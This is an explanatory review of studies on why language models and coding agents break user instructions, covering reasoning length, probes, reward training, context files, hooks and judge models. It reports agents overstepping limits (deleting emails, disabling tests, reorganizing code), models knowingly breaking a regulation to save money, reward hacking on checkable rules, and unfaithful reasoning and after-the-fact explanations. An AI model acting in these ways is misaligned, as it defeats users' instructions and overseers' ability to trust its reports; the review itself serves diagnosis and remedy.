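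| Models compared | Items | Accuracy when understood, ordinary | Accuracy when understood, reasoning | All runs, ordinary | All runs, reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | AIME | 59.1% ± 7.8 | 49.2% ± 6.8 | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | Puzzles | 40.9% ± 4.0 | 39.1% ± 4.4 | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | AIME | 45.1% ± 7.0 | 33.3% ± 6.6 | 43.4% | 29.6% |
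| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | Puzzles | 74.3% ± 3.3 | 38.3% ± 3.5 | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Puzzles | 80.0% ± 3.9 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | Puzzles | 70.1% ± 4.2 | 69.4% ± 4.3 | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The last two columns matter because the main measure doesn't count a model's failures to notice the condition. QwQ-32B noticed it in 98% of puzzle runs, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5, and so solved more puzzles overall despite a slightly lower score on the main measure. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B noticed the condition more often (96% of puzzle runs, up from 84%) but solved little more than half as many puzzles as with thinking off. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show the same drop.

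Jang and colleagues asked every model to reason step by step, so the comparison is between short and very long working. They also compared each paragraph of the working with a solution to the familiar problem and a solution to the altered version. When a reasoning model went wrong, its later paragraphs increasingly resembled the familiar solution. Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems it had understood from 33% to 54%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 75% to 31%. The extra working helps when the familiar method is right but leads the model back to that method even when it is wrong.

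The researchers describe three patterns of override. In "interpretation overload", the model tries several readings of a plain condition and settles on a wrong one, much as with the rabbits. In "input distrust", it assumes the user made a mistake. One model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, treated the statement as a typo, and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only part of the instructions, usually the latest or most prominent part.

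We would expect partial attention if a rule's influence on the model had weakened. Distrust resembles judgment, since some strange conditions really are typos, and Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting one isn't unreasonable in itself. But when they told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it had to follow the instructions, its accuracy in cases where it had understood the condition rose only from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording, and the error ranges overlapped. Suspicion of the user therefore can't be the main cause, and more of the failures come from the model repeatedly returning to a familiar solution.

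ReasoningTrap is limited evidence about rules like the 45-second wait, because its conditions are facts within a problem, not instructions about how to work. It also counts a condition as "understood" if a judge finds it reflected early in the model's working, but a model might restate a condition without grasping what follows from it.

### Newer models

The models in ReasoningTrap date from 2025 or earlier. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It tested nine, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

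The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants solved 50.5% and 80.5%, so the altered questions were not hard. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Models were also less likely to solve an altered riddle when they had memorized more of the original, which directly supports the view that habits outweigh what the user wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the altered riddles best.

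All nine models ran without a thinking mode, so the study shows that the familiar pattern still misleads recent models, but not whether reasoning makes this worse. Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't always lead models away from the user's words. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking made most of the tested models read "some" and "or" more literally. For example, people usually take "Some elephants are mammals" to imply that others aren't, but the sentence is literally true. Reading more literally is the opposite of reinterpreting "permanently infertile". Gemini-2.5-pro, which handled the exchanged operators well, is also a reasoning model.

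### Whether longer reasoning weakens ordinary rules

Two studies from May 2025 reported that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 math problems. Each problem comes with one to three rules for the response that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule on 50.7% of the problems.

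Responses with longer reasoning broke more rules, but this may be because hard problems lead to long reasoning and also distract from the rules in other ways. The researchers therefore lengthened a small model's reasoning artificially by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The share of rules it followed fell steadily as they did this more often. They also tested repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed every rule on 59.3% of items, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The distance between the rules and the answer therefore explains some of the failures, but the model still broke at least one rule on about 41% of items right after rereading them.

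Fu and colleagues also trained models themselves, so they could compare behavior before and after training, which most of the evidence on pressure to finish doesn't allow. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B kept every rule on 16.0% of items. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct mathematical answers, it did so on 10.5%, while its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%. Teaching it to imitate long worked solutions lowered compliance further, to 7.9%. This is evidence that training for results can weaken rule-following. But the model was small and already poor at following rules, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version barely changed under the same reward, from 10.0% to 9.5%.

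*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a benchmark whose instructions combine interdependent rules. When asked to reason step by step first, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%, and also scored 90.2% in its built-in thinking mode. Much of the decline may therefore come from asking weaker models to reason in a way they had little training in.

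The researchers also read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure and unusual requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and neglected a simple limit, or when it added something well meant but forbidden, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. That kind of addition is similar to the extra logging in the queue script.

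To find out why, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes as a model produces the next one. Models put less weight on the words of the rule while writing the answer when they had reasoned first. This is consistent with the rule losing force, though attention is only a rough guide to influence. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) finds signs that attention to the constraints can also be too high and get in the way of solving the task.

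Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking switched on and off, keeping the model and prompt the same in each comparison. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the models followed every rule, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family stayed level or gained up to 3.3 points.

These averages are small because larger changes in both directions partly cancel out. Switching on Qwen3's thinking changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, on 10% to 20% of the prompts. Compliance rose 5.3 points for rules that involve counting or coordinating the whole response, such as a word count, and fell 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as writing entirely in lowercase. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally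 make the split suspect, but the same groups moved in the same directions in all four Hunyuan models.

Length explains much of the loss. Thinking made some final answers longer, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When paired answers were similar in length, the drop for exact-form rules was only about 2 points.

Senthil Kumar then checked whether models that addressed the rule in their reasoning were more likely to follow it. A separate model scored how closely each passage of the reasoning matched the rule. For counting rules, this score was almost uncorrelated with success (about 0.02). The 39 cases in which thinking had turned a pass into a fail had the highest average score. That group is small, and a passage can match the rule's wording without containing a workable plan. Still, if models broke rules mainly because their reasoning stopped addressing them, the failures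 should have had the lowest scores.

Results from commercial models also suggest that reasoning does not generally weaken instruction following. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) compared 13 models on answering questions from company documents. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the fewest instruction violations, 660, and the highest count was 1,330. But GPT-5 differs from the other models in much more than reasoning, and DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, had 1,061. The 2025 claim that reasoning weakens instruction following therefore holds for some models and rules, but the choice of model seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

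### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Reasoning can also be the default that replaces a rule. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can give only an answer. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote visible reasoning in 99.9% of replies to open-ended questions.

That figure concerns a setting, but the researchers also tried a strict instruction to give only the answer. In the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, this instruction increased bare answers to open-ended questions from almost none to roughly 40%. The replies without it show that the models explain their answers by default. With the instruction, about 60% of replies therefore broke the rule by adding to the answer, as the models do by default, although some may have added only a phrase such as "The answer is".

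Average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when models followed the instruction. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore favor a model that kept explaining, as the view based on pressure to finish predicts. But the view based on habit predicts the same thing, and the models answered directly much more readily when the question offered a yes-or-no choice.

Models also often break rules about how to reason. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning, and every open model tested followed them in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces. A user who asks a model to restate every rule before starting can't assume that it will.

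### Predicting compliance from internal states

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as whether the finished answer will follow a rule. If the probe predicts this accurately before the model has written a word, the activations already contain information about the outcome.

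*Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) trained such probes on small models that are now old. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen response that followed the rule above a randomly chosen one that broke it, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of rules, but close to 0.5 on new kinds of rules. The signal also depended on the prompt's phrasing. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) likewise used activations to predict format errors, among other behaviors, before the model produced any output.

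Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, found a different result with three models and nine tasks. Their probes did no better than chance before the answer began but were right 85% to 95% of the time after it began. They conclude that models monitor a rule while writing rather than planning beforehand to follow it.

The early failure may be due to the data, since some of the responses came from existing datasets and not from the model. A model's activations from the prompt can't predict whether text it didn't write will follow a rule. The success during the answer is also less impressive than it seems, because by then the activations reflect the words of the response, including any violation. One probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than most of the probes trained on a single task, so neither study found a general signal that an answer will break a rule.

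A probe can also be weak despite a high score. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), probes tried to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best was right 83.8% of the time, far above a simple baseline of 65.0% but only 6.4 points above a stricter one. Asking the model directly predicted its behavior better than any probe did. However, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that models estimate their own compliance poorly when the errors are subtle, and that using internal states helps only somewhat.

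For the queue script, a successful probe would show that the activations differ between prompts that lead to 45-second waits and prompts that lead to growing ones. The difference might come from the rule itself, or from the length of the request or the programming language. A probe could also learn that models often fail at comma bans and then predict failure whenever the prompt mentions commas, with no sign that the model "knows" it is about to fail.

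A probe that reads the model's activations before the first word also can't explain why the same prompt succeeds in one run and fails in the next. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the activations at that point are identical in both runs, and the runs diverge only while the model is writing. The probe can at best estimate the log-odds that the model will keep the rule.

Only an experiment that changes the activations can show that a model uses the information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to make answers correct by pushing activations in directions derived from correct and incorrect answers. The outputs changed, but not as intended. The evaluations were small, but they illustrate that a pattern in the activations can predict a result without controlling it.

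### Judging a condition and acting on it

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, changed activations to separate two steps in following a rule. They gave three small open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Take a prompt with the number 8, where the answer is "dog". The researchers copied activations into that run, one layer at a time, from two other runs:

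- In one, the number was 3, so the condition was false and the answer was "cat".
- In the other, the number was still 8 but the rule had "cat" and "dog" the other way around, so the condition was true and the answer was again "cat".

If a layer carries the answer word, copying from either run should change "dog" to "cat". If it carries only whether the condition is true, copying from the second run should have no effect. In the middle layers, copying from the first run changed the answer almost every time, and copying from the second almost never did. In one 34-layer model, this pattern held up to layer 22 and reversed at layer 23, where the activations began to carry the answer word. The separation met the researchers' strict standard in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

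A model can therefore work out whether a condition holds before it chooses a response, so an agent could correctly register that three readings in a row were empty and still read the queue again. The search agents that recognized useless results but kept searching did much the same. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which a model's activations indicated whether it needed a tool but the model acted otherwise.

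This is only a possible explanation for broken rules, because Thavarasa and Sukumar analyzed only items that the models answered correctly. Their results show how models follow a simple rule, but not where a failure begins. The rules they tested also had no familiar response to compete with, since nothing in ordinary text favors "dog" for numbers above 5.

Senthil Kumar used the same copying technique on real failures. When Qwen3 kept an exact-form rule with thinking off but broke it with thinking on, he copied activations from the successful run's reading of the prompt into the failing run, before the model had written any reasoning. At least one such change restored compliance in 52% of these cases. For counting rules that failed only with thinking off, the figure was 31%. Both figures are generous because he tried dozens of changes for each failure and counted a case if any worked. Still,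 they suggest that some failures blamed on long reasoning were already likely before the model began reasoning.

### What written reasoning and later admissions are worth

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning, which researchers and users often treat as a record of why a model acted. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time. On school mathematics problems, this changed the answer about 9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 88% for o4-mini and just over 90% for two versions of DeepSeek-R1.

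Reasoning can affect a model's answer even if deleting any one sentence rarely changes it, because another sentence may make the same point. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% with reasoning, so the reasoning clearly mattered, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time.

The more serious problem for rule-breaking is that a model's reasoning can leave out what caused it. Basu and Chakraborty cite earlier work in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases. A model could likewise write increasing waits between retries out of habit and never mention the habit. If it writes in its reasoning that backoff will protect the server, that might be the real reason or just a sentence that often accompanies such code. A tester could check by editing the reasoning to state that the server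 has plenty of capacity, then letting the model continue. If the model still writes increasing waits, the stated reason probably didn't produce them.

Explanations given afterward deserve even less trust. Suppose the user asks, "Why did you ignore my 45 seconds?" and the model replies that it used its own judgment to avoid overloading the queue. The conversation now contains the rule, the faulty script and an accusation, and the model can produce a plausible explanation from those alone. The word "ignore" also suggests that the model had noticed the rule and set it aside. The Codex agent that cited an instruction to "complete all tasks" may have been reporting a real line in its prompt or producing an explanation to fit the complaint.

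When asked directly, a model may also mention something that played no part in its work. In *Silent Arbitration*, models acknowledged a conflict between their instructions far more often when asked about it than while doing the task. Asking a model to justify its steps doesn't make them matter more to its answer, either. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 40% more steps, but deleting a step changed its answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% without that instruction.

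A tester could measure how much the question itself shapes a model's explanation. After a model writes a script that follows the instruction, the tester replaces that script in the conversation with one that uses growing waits, then asks the model why it changed the interval. The model made no such decision, so any claim that it used its judgment must come from the question and the substituted script. If it gives this explanation as often as models that did write growing waits, their admissions are no evidence of what caused the change.

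## Which remedies work, and what that says about the cause

Each of the four views predicts that different remedies will work, as the table shows.

| Suspected cause | What should help | Example for the queue request |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | Naming and forbidding the default, or training on unusual rules | "Don't use growing waits" |
| The rule losing force | Repeating the rule, or moving it closer to where the model needs it | Restating "every 45 seconds" before each reading |
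| Pressure to finish | Rewarding the model for keeping the rule | A training reward that checks the interval |
| The model's own judgment | Giving the reason for the rule | "I'm comparing evenly spaced readings" |

The predictions overlap because, in the log-odds picture, anything that strengthens an instruction makes every default less likely. A reminder can therefore help even when the cause is a habit, so a remedy that fails is often more informative about the cause than one that works.

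### The layout of a context file

Developers are often told to keep context files short, and many worry that instructions in one file will weaken those in another. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such concerns in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. McMillan used a context file to instruct the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". In 200 of the sessions, which served as controls, McMillan left the file out, and none of the 1,669 resulting functions had the comment. The agent's default is therefore to omit the comment, and each omission in the other sessions was a return to that default.

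The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four features of the files.

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
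| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features (length, contradiction, position and number of files) had a statistically detectable effect on compliance. The data were about 10 times more likely if length made no difference than under the alternative McMillan tested, and about 19 times more likely in the case of contradiction. The evidence for no effect is weaker for position and number of files. Compliance was about 6 points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, and with four files than with one, and it's unclear from the experiment whether those gaps were due to chance.

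Compliance changed more within a session. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of the comment by 5.6%, which would make the odds for the fifteenth function a little under half those for the first. But the decline was steep when the agent built an analytics page and absent on average when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so other researchers would need to replicate it.

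In runs where an agent left out the comment at least once, it typically first did so at the fourth function. After that, the agents still included the comment 55% of the time. One omission therefore didn't make them leave it out for the rest of the session, as it might have if they had simply copied their own earlier work.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model overlooks a rule because of the other text in a context file of ordinary length, though a long session contains far more text than 500 lines. They also show that tidying the file won't fix the problem. The rule was already short, clear and easy to follow, and Sonnet 4.6 still broke it in about a third of the functions.

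### Reasons, conditions and bans

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept the rule's position fixed and changed its wording. They tested a similar comment rule in 86 Python tasks and counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. One version gave a direct order. Another added that a code-audit system used the comment to identify the agent's work. The others began "If you add or modify a Python function" or "Never add or modify a Python function without".

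| Model | Direct order | With a reason | "If" | "Never" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Giving a reason for this rule made almost no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points, and raised gpt-oss-120b's to a level that was still poor. If the models had broken the rule because it appeared to have no purpose, the reason should have improved compliance. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence for each wording, so Sonnet's drop may be due to that particular sentence. The comment is also a weak test of judgment, because it conflicts with no engineering custom. A reason might matter more for the 45-second wait, where a model could otherwise infer that the user would welcome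 a lighter load on the server.

All three models whose compliance varied significantly with the wording complied less with the "if" version than with the direct order. This suggests that models may also have trouble following stopping rules, since those are conditional.

Some models seem to take information about a rule into account, but it doesn't always make them more likely to follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier of printer toner. The prompt included an instruction to be cost-conscious and a state regulation requiring certified vendors, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt didn't mention penalties, ten of the models complied every time.

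The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount the company would save by choosing the cheapest vendor over the cheapest certified one. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. Across all the experiments, the regulation appeared in the models' stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they had rarely overlooked it. This is fairly good evidence that some models can recognize a rule and still decide against it. But they did so to save money, as the prompt had asked, and that is not the kind of good judgment that would justify departing from a rule.

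Bans have a mixed record too. The "never" wording did badly with Sonnet 5, although it banned leaving out a comment rather than using a familiar alternative. Tang's coding tests suggested that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why bans backfire in a small model that had to give a one-word answer while avoiding a particular word. None of these studies compares "wait 45 seconds" with "wait 45 seconds, and don't use growing waits", so the habit view's prediction about naming the default is largely untested.

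### Repeating the rule

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested reminders with three older models. With no added tasks, the models followed a formatting rule 86% to 89% of the time. With added tasks, such as arithmetic problems, compliance fell to between 67% and 88%. When the rule was under a capitalized heading and the prompt ended with a reminder, compliance was between 90% and 100%.

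However, the prompts with the reminder also left out the writing task that originally came with the rule, while the prompts without the reminder included it alongside the added tasks. The lighter workload may account for part of the gain, and it could explain why compliance was often higher than with no added tasks at all. Following a formatting rule also reduced accuracy. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 93.3% of single arithmetic problems without a formatting rule and 85.9% with one.

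In Mittal's tests, models most often dropped rules about the end of a response, such as a required closing phrase. They nearly always obeyed bans on commas or particular words. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation grows, but keep following requirements, and that restating the prohibitions every few turns restores compliance. The results may differ because Mittal tested single responses rather than long conversations.

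*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that sends reminders only when the agent needs them, such as when the agent declares a job complete with items still on its list. In the developers' early experiments, reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages. This fits Laddha and colleagues' finding that models often followed an instruction less when it was in the system prompt.

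This, together with the recovery in SEQUOR's conversations whenever the user gave a new rule, is reasonable support for the view that rules influence models less as sessions get longer. But repeating a rule doesn't always work. Qwen3-32B often broke rules it had just reread, and agents still deleted some emails right after being told not to. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which four models never followed rules that required them to refuse a contribution, even when the exact rule was in the prompt. Pressure to finish should be strongest under such rules, because they require the agent to abandon its task.

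A reminder also can't give a model a skill it lacks. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), adding a decision rule to the prompts of poker-playing agents didn't reliably make them follow it. Claude Haiku seemed to know the rule but have trouble applying it.

### Training on rules that a program can check

Training can change a model's habits and can also reward the model for keeping rules, so if training works, its success fits both the habit view and the pressure-to-finish view.

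Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on ordinary requests combined with several constraints, and rewarded them using programs that checked whether the constraints were met. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain shows that some of what the model learned carried over to constraints it had not been trained on.

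The range of numbers used in training also mattered. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. A model trained only on intervals of several minutes might therefore be less reliable with 45 seconds.

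The trained model also gave worse answers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second model that scored quality. If V is the reward from the checking programs:

Reward = V + 1, if V is above 0 and the quality score is above 7

Reward = V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and the quality score is 7 or lower

Reward = V, if V is 0 or less

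Two 2026 studies tried other ways to protect the answer. Goldstein and colleagues made the required content of each section part of the reward. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues used the original model's probabilities, as described below. The table compares each method with training on checks alone. Quality measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

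| Study and measure | Before training | Checks alone | Checks plus quality or content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pyatkin and colleagues, IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% | 30% |
| Pyatkin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues, IFBench | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Yoon and colleagues, quality from 1 to 10 | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
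| Goldstein and colleagues, AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |

The AdvancedIF benchmark scores answers against criteria written by experts. Yoon and colleagues' figures are averages over five model setups, and Goldstein and colleagues' figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

In all three studies, protecting answer quality eliminated more than half of the gain on unfamiliar rules. But some of that gain was not worth having. When Goldstein and colleagues trained their model on checks alone, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and eventually to 18, and some answers contained little more than the required words. Their own training data also used different tasks and rules, which may partly explain why it barely raised the IFBench score.

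Leading models can also meet the letter of a rule while giving a poor answer. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality on a request with no added rule. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the checking program but scored 2.00 for quality. Among the leading models they tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers, so a high score on that test is weaker evidence of useful instruction following than it appears.

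One remedy measures how likely the original model would have been to give the same answer if the request had not included the rule. A bare string of numbers would be very unlikely, but mindless repetition can be unusually likely. The remedy therefore adds a small bonus for answers whose likelihood falls between two limits, which are set using the original model's answers with and without the rule. Answers above the upper limit get no bonus.

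This method could slightly favor conventional answers, since an answer shaped by an unusual rule is less likely when the rule is absent. But the bonus is only 0.1, and breaking one of four rules lowers the score by 0.25, so following an unusual rule would still usually score higher.

Agent training provides more direct evidence about pressure to finish. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to weaken obedience to the system prompt unless the developers also train for it. Over half of the agentic tasks earned no reward because the model broke a rule in the system message before its coding could count toward the reward. The developers therefore added behavioral requirements to coding tasks and trained on examples that met them while solving the task. This supports Fu and colleagues' finding that training for results alone can weaken rule-following.

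*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a separate training stage for instruction following, which concentrates on checkable rules, mostly about text, such as length limits, templates and required keywords. None of these experiments shows whether learning to follow such rules also helps a model follow instructions about actions, like waiting 45 seconds or stopping after three empty readings.

### Letting a program keep the rule

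A rule that a program carries out no longer depends on the model's memory, habits or priorities. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes two kinds of agent loop that match the rules in the queue request. In a timed loop, a scheduler starts each round at a set interval, and the loop ends when the user cancels it or the work is complete. In a goal-based loop, the agent works until it meets a stated condition or reaches a maximum number of turns.

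The article gives "the queue is empty" as an example of completed work. That is also the usual form of the stopping rule, and a loop with only that condition might end at the first empty reading, so the user still has to specify three empty readings in a row.

Schedulers also have defaults. Claude Code's /loop command rounds intervals up to whole minutes, so it can't run every 45 seconds. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness also starts most recurring tasks late, by up to half the interval between runs (at most 30 minutes), so that many sessions don't call the service at once. The delay is the same every time for an evenly spaced task, so the spacing doesn't change. If the agent is busy when a run is due, that run waits, and the harness doesn't make up other missed runs. Recurring tasks expire after seven days. If the user gives no interval, a growing wait contradicts no instruction,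 and Claude chooses intervals between a minute and an hour, with longer ones when nothing is pending.

The stopping condition needs similar care. With Claude Code's /goal command, a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the agent has met the condition. Anthropic notes that this evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so it can judge the condition, including any turn limit, only from what appears in the conversation. If the agent reports that "the queue looks empty" without showing the readings, the evaluator has no count to check.

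A hook that runs a script can apply an exact test instead, which Anthropic calls "deterministic control". But the /goal evaluator and the equivalent hook run only at the end of a turn, so neither can interrupt an agent that keeps reading the queue mid-turn.

For this job, a plain script with a 45-second sleep and a counter is more precise than either command. If a model writes the script, it still needs to be checked for growing waits. The stand-in queue described earlier can catch them if the harness runs the test and rejects a script that fails.

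DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, argues that rule files only add text and don't bind an agent. That is right, but some of the group's own fixes have the same weakness. One is an instruction to write a plan in a file and check off each step before starting the next, but an agent can check off a step it skipped.

### Rules that a program can't enforce

Some rules, such as one allowing only "minimal" changes, call for judgment that a program can't supply. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined two versions of a chatbot that helps people reflect. The chatbot followed several countable rules, such as a length limit, but not the rules about its manner. It praised users in about half its turns despite a firm instruction not to. An instruction to challenge users, included in only one version's prompt, made no difference.

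Other rules concern steps that leave little evidence. The programmer whose hook told Claude to reread a file of coding rules could confirm that Claude opened the file and printed the right line, but not that it had taken in the rules. A stricter hook could require Claude to load every line of the file, but that still wouldn't show that Claude used the rules.

Checking afterwards doesn't help when an action can't be undone. The user has to block the action in advance, by withholding the tool or requiring approval before it runs. For example, the harness could have enforced Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting emails by blocking every deletion until Yue approved it. Blocking works well for a clearly defined action but not for a vague limit such as "don't do anything I'd regret".

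The remaining obstacle is that someone has to write and test each check. This effort makes sense for a rule that applies to thousands of jobs, but few users would write a test harness for a script they plan to run once, even though the 45-second rule is easy to check.

### A second model as reviewer

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company checks its agents' changes with both programs and a judge model. The agents change thousands of software components without direct supervision. Programs first check the formatting, build the software and run its tests, and the harness doesn't submit a change that fails. Spotify added the judge because some agents did work outside their instructions, such as reorganizing code or disabling unreliable tests. The judge receives the original prompt and the proposed change.

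Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone outside its instructions. The agent then corrected its work half the time, so about one session in eight still failed the review. These figures suggest that overstepping is common even in a system designed to prevent it. But Spotify had not formally evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many vetoes were mistaken or how many violations it approved. An agent that passed on a later attempt might also have learned to satisfy the judge without doing exactly what the prompt asked.

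A reviewer is better suited to catching silent overrides than tests of the finished software are. Given the queue request and the script, it could see that the request specifies 45 seconds but the script doubles its waits. Anthropic's guide to loops also recommends a reviewer with fresh context, because the main agent's reasoning won't influence it. If the agent had watched the queue itself instead of writing a script, the finished change wouldn't show the wrong interval, so the reviewer would also need the record of the agent's commands.

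If Spotify's judge was usually right, many of the agents that broke their instructions were able to follow them, so inability probably doesn't explain those cases. But a veto reminds the agent of the instruction, shows it that it overstepped, and keeps it from finishing until it complies, so these cases don't show which of the four views is correct.
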